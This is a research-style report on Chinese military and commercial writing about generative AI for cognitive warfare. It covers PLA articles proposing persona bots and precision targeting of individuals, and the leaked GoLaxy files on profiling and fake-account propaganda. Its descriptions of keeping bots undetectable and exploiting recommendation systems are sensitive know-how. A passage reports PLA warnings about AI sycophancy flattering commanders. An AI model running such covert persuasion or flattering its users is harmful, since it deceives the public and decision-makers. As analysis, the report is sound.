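# Chinese military and commercial writing on generative AI for cognitive warfare since ChatGPT

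## Cognitive warfare in Chinese military thought before ChatGPT

Cognitive warfare is the attempt to gain an advantage in a conflict by changing how an opponent's public, soldiers or leaders perceive events and make decisions. Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, were discussing it well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then they have also asked how text-generating language models could aid such campaigns and how a hostile country could use them against China. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University publicized 399 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that claimed to sell such a capability to the Chinese state.

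Chinese military writing from before ChatGPT is mostly evidence that people proposed capabilities for cognitive warfare. Showing that anyone in China built, bought or used these capabilities, or got results from them, requires separate evidence for each claim, but accounts of the subject often conflate them. The writing also includes a fairly frank list of what was not working, which explains much of the later interest in language models.

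### What cognitive domain operations are

The PLA's main term is "cognitive domain operations" (认知域作战). Naganuma (2025), in *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴*, compares Chinese, Russian and Western concepts and traces the term to an article from about 2015 in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper. In October 2022, Liu Shuguang, a PLA Daily contributor, defined these operations as a contest over consciousness and thought, in peace as well as war, in which one side selects, processes and passes on information to sway judgments, change perceptions, win people over and so turn events in its favor. Ideally, the opponent gives in with little or no fighting.

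In the mid-2000s, the PLA developed the Three Warfares: public opinion warfare, psychological warfare and legal warfare. Work on social media fell under public opinion warfare. In *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations*, testimony he gave to a US congressional commission as a RAND Corporation researcher, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) interprets cognitive domain operations as a technological update of this earlier concept. The Three Warfares date from what the PLA calls "informatization", the age of networks and data, while cognitive domain operations are meant for "intelligentization", the age of AI.

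The update also widened the field. PLA authors list four activities under the new heading: "reading the brain" (working out what others think), "controlling the brain" (influencing them), "resembling the brain" (modeling computers on the brain) and "strengthening the brain" (improving one's own side's thinking). The heading can therefore cover both a fake Facebook account and a brain-computer headset for training special forces. This report focuses on influence operations, which are organized attempts to shape opinion or behavior and belong mainly to "controlling the brain".

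The party directs propaganda in general, and its work is much larger than the army's. The Central Propaganda Department shapes the official line. The United Front Work Department cultivates people outside the party, including overseas Chinese and Taiwanese with family on the mainland, and police and intelligence bodies spread favorable stories through contractors. Naganuma distinguishes the PLA's concept of cognitive warfare from this wider propaganda because PLA writers tie it to military operations and victory. The line between the two is not always clear, though. In October 2023 the state broadcaster called on its own organization to get better at winning "cognitive war", a rare public use of the phrase by a party or government body.

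Naganuma takes his distinction between cyber and cognitive warfare from a 2020 study by NATO and Johns Hopkins University. Cyber warfare spreads malicious software, while cognitive warfare spreads malicious information and tries to alter how people process what they receive. One campaign can easily do both, for example by stealing a politician's emails (a cyberattack) and publishing a doctored selection to ruin her (a cognitive attack). Naganuma objects that the NATO work's general definitions leave out who is acting and why, and so miss both the Chinese Communist Party's aim of reshaping the international order and the army's aim of winning a war. PLA authors cite ancient Chinese maxims about attacking the heart, but he finds no Chinese equivalent of Russia's "reflexive control", a worked-out theory of feeding an opponent prepared information so that he freely makes the decision one wants.

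### Three domains, and whether they are doctrine

Many PLA authors now divide war into a physical domain (forces and territory), an information domain (data and networks) and a cognitive domain (perceptions, beliefs and decisions). The scheme draws heavily on American writing on "network-centric warfare", which used these three and added a social domain. An August 2003 PLA Daily article on the cognitive domain dealt largely with sensors, networks and better battlefield awareness, and the enemy's public became a central target only later.

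Some PLA researchers, often specialists in influence operations, go further and call the cognitive domain the new focus of war. They start from existing PLA theory, which seeks to defeat an enemy's forces as a system rather than wear down every unit. If the aim is to win with as little destruction as possible, they reason, the real target is the enemy's decision to surrender, because that decision ends the war.

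Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission in February 2024 that this was not yet the official PLA view. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's National Defense University, lists space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and "intelligence" as new domains of war, but not cognition. The PLA's official dictionary of military terms has no entries for the cognitive terms either, though it dates from 2011, before they caught on.

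Chinese military thinking on cognitive warfare has since moved closer to doctrine, but apparently has not reached it. In December 2025 Naganuma still found no agreed or authoritative Chinese standard for the word "domain" itself. Earlier that year, in March, Chinese military researchers published, for restricted distribution, a concept for rapidly capturing and subduing Taipei. In *Total War on Taipei*, Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2026) take the concept as a sign that China "explores" giving cognitive effects a higher place in its vision of war. The episode notes to Wang and Wiley (2026), *Inside China's Cognitive Campaign to Break Taiwan's Will to Fight*, also use "explores", which suggests research rather than adopted doctrine.

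A text's value as evidence depends heavily on where it appeared. A PLA Daily article is a signed opinion in an official newspaper. Its publication shows that the editors found the idea acceptable, and a run of similar articles shows that the idea is spreading, but an article does not commit the army to anything. Contributors also disagree. Some expect weapons that act on the brain, while another doubted in 2021 that they would arrive soon. A paper in a military journal usually has more technical detail and shows that somebody spent time, perhaps grant money, on the problem. The author's employer matters a great deal, since a paper from an operational unit may reflect that unit's plans. Official textbooks, such as the National Defense University's 2014 introduction to the Three Warfares, are better evidence of settled thinking, but they lag by years and, like the articles and papers, are not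 orders or budgets.

### Why the party calls it defense

The PLA's first duty is to keep the party in power, and the party has long regarded foreign information as a danger to its rule. Officials speak of "ideological security", "cultural security" and, more recently, "cognitive security". China blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2009, after dissidents used them to publicize unrest in Tibet and Xinjiang. Protesters in the Arab Spring then organized on American platforms and brought down authoritarian governments. A 2023 RAND paper, *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media* (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga et al.), dates the party's specific fear of social media to those years. Press and research reports about covert American accounts almost certainly increased that fear.

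If foreign criticism of the party is already an attack, a Chinese campaign to counter it is defense, wherever it takes place. The US Defense Department described this logic in 2023, and some Chinese authors have argued along these lines. Chinese intelligence analysts who favored interfering in foreign elections through social media presented the idea as a response to American practice. Li Bicheng, the researcher discussed below, wrote of a Western "online ideological offensive toward China" that aimed to topple the country.

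The fear looks real, and it is also useful to a party that, as Marcellino and colleagues observe, draws strength from a constant search for enemies. Either way, readers can infer very little about what an operation would involve from the word "defensive" in a PLA article.

### What PLA authors said was going wrong

PLA researchers have complained for years that the military has too few people who speak foreign languages well and too little understanding of other societies. Translation software only partly solves this, because an operator posing as an American or a Taiwanese also needs to know the jokes, slang and local quarrels. Chinese censorship keeps most people in China off the sites where they could learn these. Some authors added that PLA organizations did not share data with one another.

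Chinese operators targeting Taiwan sometimes posted in the simplified characters used on the mainland instead of the traditional ones used in Taiwan. Foreign researchers judged the effect on Taiwan's 2020 elections to be minimal at best, though they saw political and social polarization worsen somewhat.

The information campaign around Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei in August 2022, when she was Speaker of the US House of Representatives, is a late example from before ChatGPT. Taiwan's defense ministry counted 272 items of disputed information from the Chinese side between August 1 and midday on August 8. Of these, 130 targeted military and civilian morale, and 31 appeared before the PLA's exercises began. Naganuma concludes that cognitive domain operations had moved from theory into practice. The evidence of the PLA's involvement is uneven, because most of the material came from anonymous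 accounts. The clearest item is a photograph that the PLA's Eastern Theater Command posted under its own name, showing a Chinese sailor watching a Taiwanese frigate through binoculars. Taiwanese fact-checkers found traces of compositing in it. Here too, differences between mainland and Taiwanese usage helped expose the campaign.

### Base 311 and Li Bicheng

Base 311 is the only operational PLA unit known to specialize in influence operations. The Jamestown Foundation's *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan* quotes a 2013 study that placed the base at "the forefront of applied psychological operations and propaganda directed against Taiwan". During the military reforms that began in 2015, the base moved from the General Political Department to the new Strategic Support Force, which combined cyber and psychological warfare. The PLA broke up that force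 in 2024.

Two 2018 articles by the base's researchers are unusually practical. One calls for equipment that could publish to social platforms in real time, synthesize voices and track the mood of internet users. The other explains how to spread a political message on Facebook by joining an existing community, chatting about harmless things, attracting little notice, and introducing the message when the moment comes. That year Taiwan accused the Strategic Support Force of interfering in its local elections through social media, but published no specific evidence.

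Li Bicheng spent his career at PLA research institutions and is now a professor at Huaqiao University, a civilian post. He no longer claims a PLA affiliation, but according to Beauchamp-Mustafaga he still writes with PLA researchers and receives PLA research money. In 2024 RAND published a 183-page study of him, *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying and Love*, by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues. The Washington Times (2024) reported that RAND described him as China's leading military researcher on information warfare, but RAND's newsletter, *China, AI, and Social Media Manipulation* (2024), says only that he "may be."

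Li's first design was a system for "online public opinion struggle", described in an article that RAND dates to October 2016 and Huaqiao University's list dates to 2015. In it, he called for the ability to plant falsehoods ("online information deception") and steer discussion ("online public opinion guidance"). *网络舆论斗争的全域一体化联合作战* (Li, 2016) treated the same struggle as a matter for joint military operations.

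By 2019 he was writing with a researcher from Base 311, and the diagnosis had become specific. Existing "post generation is mechanized without regard for personality, occupation, and age differences", the authors complained, so platforms easily identified and deleted the posts. They wanted software agents that could do five things:

1. receive a picture of current opinion, and orders for guiding it, from a command center;
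2. choose a text-generation model to suit the topic, style and emotional tone of those orders, and write posts in a particular character;
3. adjust timing and method as opinion shifts;
4. publish the posts in keeping with that character's habits;
5. coordinate with other agents.

A 2020 article by Li and three coauthors laid this out as a single chain. Orders set the theme and tone, trained models turn them into posts, another component chooses when and how to release them, and the posts go out to various websites. The 2024 RAND study, as reported by The Washington Times, reconstructs a wider system from Li's work. It starts with data mining and surveillance of online opinion, then produces "ammunition" for particular audiences, including imitated voices and stitched video, and sends it out en masse by text message, email, forums and social media, including Facebook and X. People would still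 supervise the process.

The second item on the 2019 list was the one still missing, because nobody could yet generate large numbers of posts that sounded like different people. Language models later did this. Marcellino and colleagues think the models' ability to plan and act with some independence may also help with timing, delivery and coordination. They expect operators to keep obtaining fake accounts the same way, and note that believable text may still fail to persuade anybody.

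It is unclear whether the PLA built Li's system. The same RAND authors believe he has "likely" helped the army use AI in information warfare, which they infer from his subject, funding and coauthors. This is decent evidence of a serious research program with military connections, but only weak evidence that the program produced a working product. Li was still using older tools when ChatGPT appeared. In January 2023 he and a coauthor published a method for putting more convincing emotion into machine-written text, built on BERT, an earlier Google language model.

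## What Chinese military authors say language models can do

Chinese military authors paid little attention to ChatGPT in its first few months. PLA Daily did carry an article on generative AI on December 8, 2022, by Zhang Zhiwei, a lecturer at the PLA's Nanjing Political College. In *The PLA on Generative AI + NYC Meetup!* (2023), a set of translated excerpts from the military press, Irene Zhang found him frank about its uses for "initiators of military action". Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 2024 testimony dates the PLA's real attention to March 2023. On March 21, the well-known PLA researcher Hu Xiaofeng asked in PLA Daily how readers should view ChatGPT. *China’s military kicks off debate on use of ChatGPT*, a South China Morning Post report by Zhang Tong, wrongly describes an article of April 13 as the armed forces' first public discussion of the software, since Hu's appeared more than three weeks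 earlier.

Influence was a minor theme from the start. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. He found 132 on military AI, of which 40 concerned decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons and only 14 cognitive domain operations. Article counts can also exaggerate how many people hold an idea, because authors republish their work. Two of the main articles discussed below reappeared in other journals within months, with much the same text.

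### Bots that hold a conversation

In April 2023 Zhou Zhongyuan, Liu Xiaoyi and Li Qingwei published an article on ChatGPT and military security in the journal *Command Information System and Technology*. Zhou is a civilian at the 28th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that supplies command systems to the PLA.

The authors were interested in social bots, which are social media accounts run wholly or partly by software. An operator would give each bot a personality, a position and leanings. A language model would write posts to match, answer other users and keep up conversations over a long period. They argued that eventually nobody would notice the bots, which would become "cognitive shaping tools".

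They compared this with the "online water army" (网络水军), the Chinese name for people who post under false identities to simulate popular opinion. These people have to be paid, and older bots could repeat a slogan but not defend it against objections. Marcellino and colleagues made a similar point in their 2023 RAND paper, writing that the advance was in "the plausibility of the messenger rather than the message".

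The idea was technically sound but incomplete. In April 2023, ChatGPT kept no memory between conversations, so an operator would have had to store each persona's history separately and feed it back to the model. This is ordinary software engineering, and GoLaxy claimed to sell something similar.

### Messages for one person

In June 2023 Chen Changxiao and three coauthors published an article in *Military Digest* calling ChatGPT a "new weapon" in cognitive domain operations. They thought it could support "precision cognitive attacks" (精准认知攻击), meaning messages tailored to one person or a small group using collected data. In their description, ChatGPT would work out a target's preferences from a "personalized user portrait", write a message to suit those preferences and deliver it.

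Three researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, Huang Yanlong, Wu Qiong and Jiang Rilie, had explained such portraits in more detail in PLA Daily on March 21. Software collects a person's financial records, communications and other data, partly by crawling websites and mining logs. It turns the data into labels, which they compare to the pixels of a picture because more labels make a sharper portrait. It then groups similar people together, and social platforms and search engines push suitable content to each group. The targets' later behavior is used to update the portraits, and the cycle repeats.

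None of this requires a language model. The three authors wrote about "intelligent algorithms" of the kind that already choose what people see online, and Takagi found that PLA Daily authors compared the method to Western companies' use of browsing and shopping records to place advertisements. A language model changes the writing step, because a propaganda office that could once produce only one text per group can now produce one per person. Beauchamp-Mustafaga writes that social media made influence operations targeted and that generative AI could make them tailored. The method still depends on good personal data, which a language model does not provide.

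### Information cocoons

Chen Changxiao and his coauthors also wanted to use the model on whole societies. They wrote that an attacker could weaken the hold of mainstream values and set groups against one another by creating or reinforcing "information cocoons" (信息茧房), closed environments in which people see mostly one kind of view.

They admitted that older attempts at this had worked badly because operators had to attach themselves to topics that were already trending, which was expensive and made them easy to spot and defeat. They expected ChatGPT to be cheaper, faster and more discreet, and to "effectively and efficiently promote the formation of various small groups".

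This proposal is the weakest as written. The article credits ChatGPT with sorting crowds and delivering information precisely, but in 2023 ChatGPT answered users' questions and had no control over anyone's news feed. The platforms' recommendation systems do the sorting. An outside operator with a language model can flood existing groups with suitable material, which may well harden those groups, but still has to get it past the platform. The article also describes improvements in deepfakes "brought by ChatGPT", which at the time produced only text. It seems to use the product's name for generative AI in general, so it is poor evidence of technical planning.

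### Chatbots that shift their users' values

Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan work at the Political Work Research Institute of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. Their PLA Daily article of April 4, 2023, described how a chatbot itself could influence its users, without fake accounts. They argued that developers determine a model's political stance by choosing its training data, and that users gradually absorb this stance as they come to rely on the model's answers. Chen and Xu gave the Chinese share of ChatGPT's training data as 0.1 percent and considered ChatGPT's cultural leanings obvious.

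Chinese military authors described several ways language models can influence their users. A free and convenient product creates habits, as American operating systems and internet services did earlier. A chatbot that acts as a confidant gains the trust of lonely people. A system that gives one answer to a question can turn American values into the "standard answer". This last method differs most clearly from older propaganda, because a chatbot's user sees a single reply from an apparently neutral assistant, while a reader of a foreign newspaper knows that it is foreign and can compare it with another.

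Chen and Xu presented this as something the United States could do to China. China could do the same to the United States, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no PLA author calling on Beijing to build a pro-party bias into publicly available models. He added that doing so may be unnecessary. Chinese rules already require companies to censor political content in their public models, so those models will probably follow the party's line wherever people use them.

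### Forged leaders

In July 2023 Zhang Guangsheng wrote that generative AI could quickly forge the appearance, voice, emotions and expressions of "political targets". He said it could also tailor content to those targets' preferences and mobilize public opinion on a chosen subject. He called precise attacks on political figures a general trend in hybrid warfare and cited alleged American efforts to "demonize" Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela.

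Beauchamp-Mustafaga includes Zhang in his survey of PLA views but gives no affiliation for him. Zhang's article appeared in *Frontiers* (人民论坛·学术前沿), which is not a military journal, so the article is doubtful evidence of the PLA's views.

PLA authors have long written about "public opinion decapitation" (舆论斩首), the destruction of popular support for an enemy leader, which they regard as a tactic the United States used in the wars against Iraq and Libya. They have discussed manipulated video since at least 2011. Generative AI makes the forgeries cheaper to produce, and in Zhang's version they also target the leader himself. Takagi (2026) concludes in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* that Chinese ideas for intimidating elites and directly manipulating senior decision-makers "remain largely theoretical". He found that the PLA Daily essays of 2023 and 2024 dealt mainly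 with mass persuasion.

### Warning or proposal?

Much of this writing describes what the United States might do to China. For instance, Zhang Guangsheng wrote that Washington was working on an "influence machine" that would combine machine-written content, personal targeting and intensive distribution. An American reader could easily think he was describing what Chinese authors want for themselves.

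The March 21 article from the National University of Defense Technology attributes to "foreign militaries" both the use of crawlers and log mining in cognitive warfare and the view that spreading particular ideologies can cause disorder. Irene Zhang notes that the article does not specify whether the PLA hoped to use these techniques or expected to face them.

Two other PLA Daily articles cast doubt on the attribution of these ideas to foreigners. "How to Achieve Precision Strikes in Cognitive Domain Operations" had appeared five days earlier, and one of its two authors was a Jiang Rilie, apparently the same man. Then on May 9 Wang Ligong and He Bing recommended that "we" build portraits of individual opponents and groups by mining data on their interests, behavior and personal relationships, and send them material that would change their attitude to war. The university's researchers had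 ascribed nearly the same list to foreigners seven weeks before.

Wang and He's article was the most open that spring in recommending offensive measures for China's own use. They wanted the Chinese side to speak first, so that opponents would have to prove themselves. They said it should express its views through "the words of others" and mix truth with falsehood, so that the enemy could not check its claims and would make wrong decisions. But the article contained no plan for using a language model. It mentioned ChatGPT only as a sign that AI was changing the world, and the tools it listed were big data, cloud computing, the Internet of Things and blockchain.

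Chen Changxiao and his coauthors argued that generative AI would make offensive operations broader, faster, harder to detect and easier to "integrate" into daily life. In 2022, Long Yameng and Zhou Yang had written in *Military Correspondent* that "we must have the courage to use social bots" to drown out the enemy's social networks. They justified this as a response to Western smears.

The threat descriptions can reasonably be read as a guide to Chinese intentions, because PLA authors habitually discuss methods by attributing them to the United States and often cite the American threat to justify Chinese efforts in response. Beauchamp-Mustafaga argues that the focus on threats "should not be exculpatory", since the PLA already runs influence operations online and the articles at least show that its researchers understand the technology.

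But many of the warnings are probably sincere. Beauchamp-Mustafaga himself calls the depth of PLA researchers' concern "difficult to overstate". Chen and Xu concluded from their own list that China should defend itself by protecting data and developing Chinese products. Civilian scholars, who do not run military operations, express related worries. Jia and Wang (2025), in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响*, expect generative AI to make every country's cognitive warfare more effective and conflict between states more likely. Huang and Yao (2024), in *“再塑造”与“高风险”*, warn that ideological attacks on China will become harder to resist.

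Military research on generative AI also doesn't establish a decision to use it as a weapon. The US Air Force's research institute on China published a survey of this writing in 2023, Baughman's *China's ChatGPT War*, and noted in its introduction that the Air Force secretary had asked his scientific advisers to look into generative AI. Researchers from the Strategic Support Force, who would probably have helped build a Chinese system, published relatively little on the subject in 2023. Beauchamp-Mustafaga takes this as one sign that the PLA was not yet moving toward development.

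The threat descriptions are also unreliable. In April 2023 Wang Wenbo, a columnist for the PLA's social media brand, wrote that Reuters had released thirty deepfake videos during the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan. Reuters had identified and reported them. Irene Zhang suspects that he changed the verb deliberately, since other Chinese outlets had it right. A text like that is much better evidence of what the army wants its readers to believe than of American capabilities or Chinese plans.

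A warning about a technique shows that its author understands it, and an article that says "we should" shows that its author wants to use it, but neither shows that the PLA has decided to do so. Some outside accounts overlook this distinction. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), from the US think tank FPRI, refers to China's "homegrown cognitive warfare doctrine" and says Beijing is already "leveraging" AI for cognitive warfare. The articles alone are not enough evidence for either claim.

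### What the authors doubt

As early as March 2023, Hu Xiaofeng wrote in an article that generative AI "should neither be underestimated nor overestimated", and listed problems with the models' training data, trustworthiness and lack of transparency. Others listed the same problems. Takagi found PLA Daily authors explaining that ChatGPT predicts the next word from patterns in its training data, so its answers are more or less random on military subjects missing from those data. An enemy could also corrupt the data.

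These doubts matter more for some tasks than others. The shortage of data mostly affects combat. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of more than 100 articles and news items from January 2024 to July 2025, found that researchers worried about missing data on underwater environments and air battles. But social media posts are plentiful. Invented facts are dangerous in an intelligence report, but much less of a problem for an operator who intends to mislead people anyway.

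Missing cultural references is a more direct problem for influence work, and PLA operators already struggled with it. A May 2023 PLA Daily article on science fiction pointed out that AI needs a lot of context to handle puns, historical allusions and cultural symbols. Beauchamp-Mustafaga still thought generative AI would "almost certainly" improve on what the PLA had.

Language models can also produce output that the party cannot accept. Zhou Zhongyuan and his coauthors reported asking ChatGPT where COVID-19 came from and getting the answer "China". Beauchamp-Mustafaga observes that even covert Chinese operations abroad seem to stay within approved talking points, so officials might avoid generative AI for fear of trouble at home. Or they could train politically reliable models, though these would probably be lower in quality. The problem is worst for the most ambitious proposal, the conversational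 bot, because censors can't approve thousands of live conversations in advance as they can a batch of posts.

Oddly, Wang and colleagues found no PLA article or report specifically about developing "politically reliable" AI, even though civilian authorities were issuing several rules on AI-generated content at the time. They suggest that the PLA may simply assume any system it uses will be politically sound, but they do not say whether that assumption is justified.

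Zhou's group also worried that China was behind in language models. In April 2023, they reported that Chinese experts thought domestic companies were two to three years behind ChatGPT, and said that the defense industry's models lagged far behind those of civilian companies. This worry is now dated, since authors writing in 2025 had DeepSeek.

### From 2024 to 2026

Xiao Xiong's *浅谈生成式人工智能在认知战塑势阶段的运用* (2024) addresses influence most directly. It deals with the preparatory or "shaping" phase of cognitive warfare, the long period in which one side tries to create favorable conditions before a confrontation. This phase takes a lot of time and money to show results, and Xiao sees cheap machine-written content as a great advantage there. He writes about using the technology rather than being its victim, and says that how to do so effectively "must be discussed". The article is franker than most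 from 2023, but it offers a reason to use generative AI rather than a plan for doing so. It also carries little institutional weight, since Xiao works at the command college of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force separate from the PLA, and published in a magazine called *Digital Design* (数码设计).

Meanwhile, other authors began to worry that AI could impair the PLA's own thinking. According to Wang and colleagues, Chinese scholars warned in 2024 that enemies could use AI-generated disinformation to disrupt the PLA's judgment and strategic decisions, and that fake signals, maps and videos could deceive its AI systems. In 2023 Chen Changxiao and his coauthors had discussed information cocoons as a way to divide a society. By 2024 military authors were warning that algorithms could put a PLA commander in one by showing him only the options that fit patterns they had already found.

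PLA Daily warned in June 2026 about "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is plainly false. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the newspaper called it a "severe threat" to command decisions. A flattering model could confirm a commander's prejudices and ignore alternatives, cutting him off from other views without any enemy involvement. The newspaper also described generative AI as moving rapidly into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming.

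*Artificial Eyes*, a 2025 study by the US threat intelligence company Recorded Future, found that the PLA had designed methods and systems for applying generative AI to intelligence tasks. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes research by military institutions on where DeepSeek and other models could be deployed, and reports that some pilots were already under way.

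Published writing on influence shows no comparable progress. Xiao's article is no more detailed than Zhou's from the year before, and both are less detailed than the five-part specification for software agents that Li Bicheng and his coauthor from Base 311 published in 2019. The RAND review by Wang and colleagues found an overwhelming emphasis on weapons and "kill chains", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, with logistics second. But the review is weak evidence about influence, because they set out to study those two subjects and drew mostly on engineering and computing journals. They list the PLA's use of advanced AI for propaganda and cognitive warfare as a question for future research. They also note that sensitive work on other subjects missing from the journals may appear only in classified or internal publications, and the same could well be true of detailed plans for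 covert influence.

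## GoLaxy and the companies that sell opinion monitoring and manipulation

Detailed internal plans for covert influence became public in 2025, but they came from a company, GoLaxy, rather than the army. GoLaxy is part of what Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, calls China's "public sentiment" industry, made up of companies that sell tools for monitoring and steering online opinion, mostly to party and government offices. Most of these customers worry about Chinese rather than foreign opinion. The party treats an uncontrolled online outcry as a failure of government, and such an outcry can damage the careers of the officials responsible.

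### From monitoring to managed commenting

GoLaxy was advertising a Public Opinion Monitoring System by 2009. Its promotional material used the 2008 Sanlu milk powder scandal as an example of a crisis the product would help clients manage. Demand widened in 2016, when a central government directive made offices at every level responsible for responding promptly to such incidents. Propaganda departments, police bureaus, universities, hospitals, courts and tax bureaus all bought monitoring services. No company dominates the market. Many vendors belong to state media such as People's Daily and Xinhua, and offices often buy from local firms.

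An office that finds criticism online can censor it or send commenters to drown it out. The Communist Youth League alone organizes a part-time network of 20 million volunteer commenters, and companies now sell software to manage them. A platform called "Army Dog" lets an administrator assign tasks, distribute talking points, set the timing and placement of comments, and track the results. Ohlberg finds that these products still rely heavily on human labor, although vendors call them "smart". One such system, from Beijing Wisdom Star, mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance.

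Chinese offices generally can't censor foreign platforms, so they post comments there instead. They watch these platforms partly because Chinese citizens and the diaspora use them, so a domestic scandal can start there. Ohlberg reports that even authorities in small cities with little international exposure want their suppliers to cover Western social media and control thousands of fake accounts.

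Military and intelligence units have more ambitious aims abroad, but they rarely disclose what they buy. Beijing TRS Information Technology, a publicly listed company, names the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, and several defense units among its customers. It also sells a commenting system, but it is not publicly known whether those customers use it. Eefung, a company in Hunan, shares a data-processing research center with the National University of Defense Technology, whose researchers described "user portraits" in PLA Daily in 2023. These ties are good evidence that the companies have access to the military, but they don't show which products, if any, it bought from them.

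Taiwan's National Security Bureau said in a January 2026 report that China's internet regulator, the United Front Work Department and the PLA's Cyberspace Force had ordered technology companies to build a database of commenters and automated programs for running bot accounts (Taipei Times, 2026). The bureau is an interested party, and the newspaper's account gives no contracts or company names.

### A company from the Academy of Sciences

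The Vanderbilt researchers say that the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded GoLaxy in 2010, though the name already appears in the 2009 advertising. Ohlberg traces the company to a software laboratory set up at the institute in 1998. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes a common pattern in which the academy develops talent and research, then spins off firms such as GoLaxy and the censorship supplier Geedge Networks to turn the technology into products for the state.

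Corporate records contradict GoLaxy's claim to be an independent business with no government affiliation. The Wire China found that government entities beneficially own almost a third of the company. The largest shareholder is Sugon, a state-controlled supercomputer company on the US export blacklist, and the institute holds 20 percent through its asset management arm. A Sugon vice president sits on GoLaxy's board and has also been GoLaxy's president. The Wire China names Yu Zhihua as chairman, while Ohlberg names Cheng Xueqi, but both men come from the academy.

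GoLaxy's internal papers make it even harder to separate the company from the institute. One version of a speech about the company's propaganda system credits "the Zhongke Tianji team", using GoLaxy's Chinese name. Another version, written for a visit by the academy's leaders, presents the same system as the work of the institute's own laboratory. Both versions put the team at about 50 people.

The first version also lists customers: the State Council's Hong Kong and Macao Affairs Office, the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence bureau of the PLA's Joint Staff Department, and front-line units of the Strategic Support Force, which at the time included Base 311. The speaker says only that these bodies had deployed "some" of the system's technology. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that, according to former US officials, American spy agencies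 had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence and internal security agencies. That confirmation doesn't extend to the military units.

### How the files became public

In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, received a link to a collection of Chinese-language PDFs. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* identifies the sender only as a security researcher. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein thought at first that the files were spam, and he pasted passages into a language model to find out what they were. He then took the 399 pages to Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and was initially "very skeptical".

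The two men announced the find in August 2025 in *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*, a guest essay for The New York Times that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted. The Times also published a separate news report. On September 8 the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released the pages so other researchers could check the first articles' claims.

The leaker was apparently an employee angry about pay and working conditions, so the collection is probably what one person could copy, not a full record of the company's work. It contains speeches, sales targets, design documents, research proposals, slides and a weekly report on Taiwan. Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. At least one, a specification for an intelligence monitoring system, is dated March 6, 2024.

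GoLaxy dismissed the Times's information as "misinformation", but after the newspaper contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website. That is easier to explain if the files are genuine than if they are forged. Genuine files can still contain boasts, especially when someone is asking for money, as the speaker to the academy's leaders was.

### How the Smart Propaganda System works

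GoLaxy calls its main influence product the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. The speeches describe a process that starts with collecting data and ends with posting messages from fake accounts.

GoLaxy claims to draw on eight million sources, including news media, social networks and messaging services, and to cover Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States and India. The Times, citing the files, reports that each day the company collects tens of millions of items from the Chinese platform Weibo, 1.8 million articles from WeChat, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook. Software sorts the material by the day's main political events and identifies which side each media outlet and account takes.

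An undated paper on the profiling system reports a collection of 32 million Twitter accounts and 246 million tweets. The team wanted to add each user's sex, age, occupation, location and education. Goldstein and Benson write that GoLaxy builds "dynamic psychological profiles" covering a person's values and vulnerabilities. The team told the academy that it had a first version of psychological profiling for groups, and a research proposal lists analyzing psychological weaknesses as a goal. But the design document for the group analysis module describes much the same information an advertising company would keep. Its database holds names, birthdays, locations, follower counts and numbers of posts, and its charts cover activity, keywords and topics.

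**Message generation.** The system could continue a sentence, suggest source material, draft a long text, and reword a text in several ways without changing its meaning. The speakers present these functions as help for human writers. They also describe looking for logical gaps in an opponent's statements and disagreements within the opponent's side.

**Personas and distribution.** The team told the academy's leaders that it had built up "several hundred" humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, and had developed a single control panel for posting, commenting and reposting in batches. A slide deck on maintaining accounts lists twelve platforms. Each invented person has a nationality, language, interests, social role and political leaning, and the software keeps the account's behavior consistent with that profile. Platforms search for accounts that act together,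 so each account is meant to look like one ordinary user with steady habits. Ohlberg points out that this makes the accounts harder to detect but more work to run in large numbers.

The whole process resembles the one Li Bicheng and his coauthors described in 2020, though that alone doesn't show that he has ties to the company. It also matches the military authors' idea of precision cognitive attacks, at least in theory.

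Platforms control the news feed, an obstacle that Chen Changxiao and his coauthors did not address. In a research proposal that does, GoLaxy's authors proposed to study how recommendation systems choose content, find the systems' weaknesses and exploit them to deliver messages covertly to selected users. The proposal sets out goals and research topics but no results.

### Hong Kong and "Zero Covid"

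The Times reports that GoLaxy identified some 180,000 Twitter accounts and then pushed out messages that played down opposition to the national security law Beijing imposed on Hong Kong in 2020. According to GoLaxy's papers, its profiling team estimated that Hong Kong had about 750,000 Twitter users, aimed to profile 200,000 of them, and inferred from account data who lived there. The 180,000 were therefore local users GoLaxy was observing, whatever their politics.

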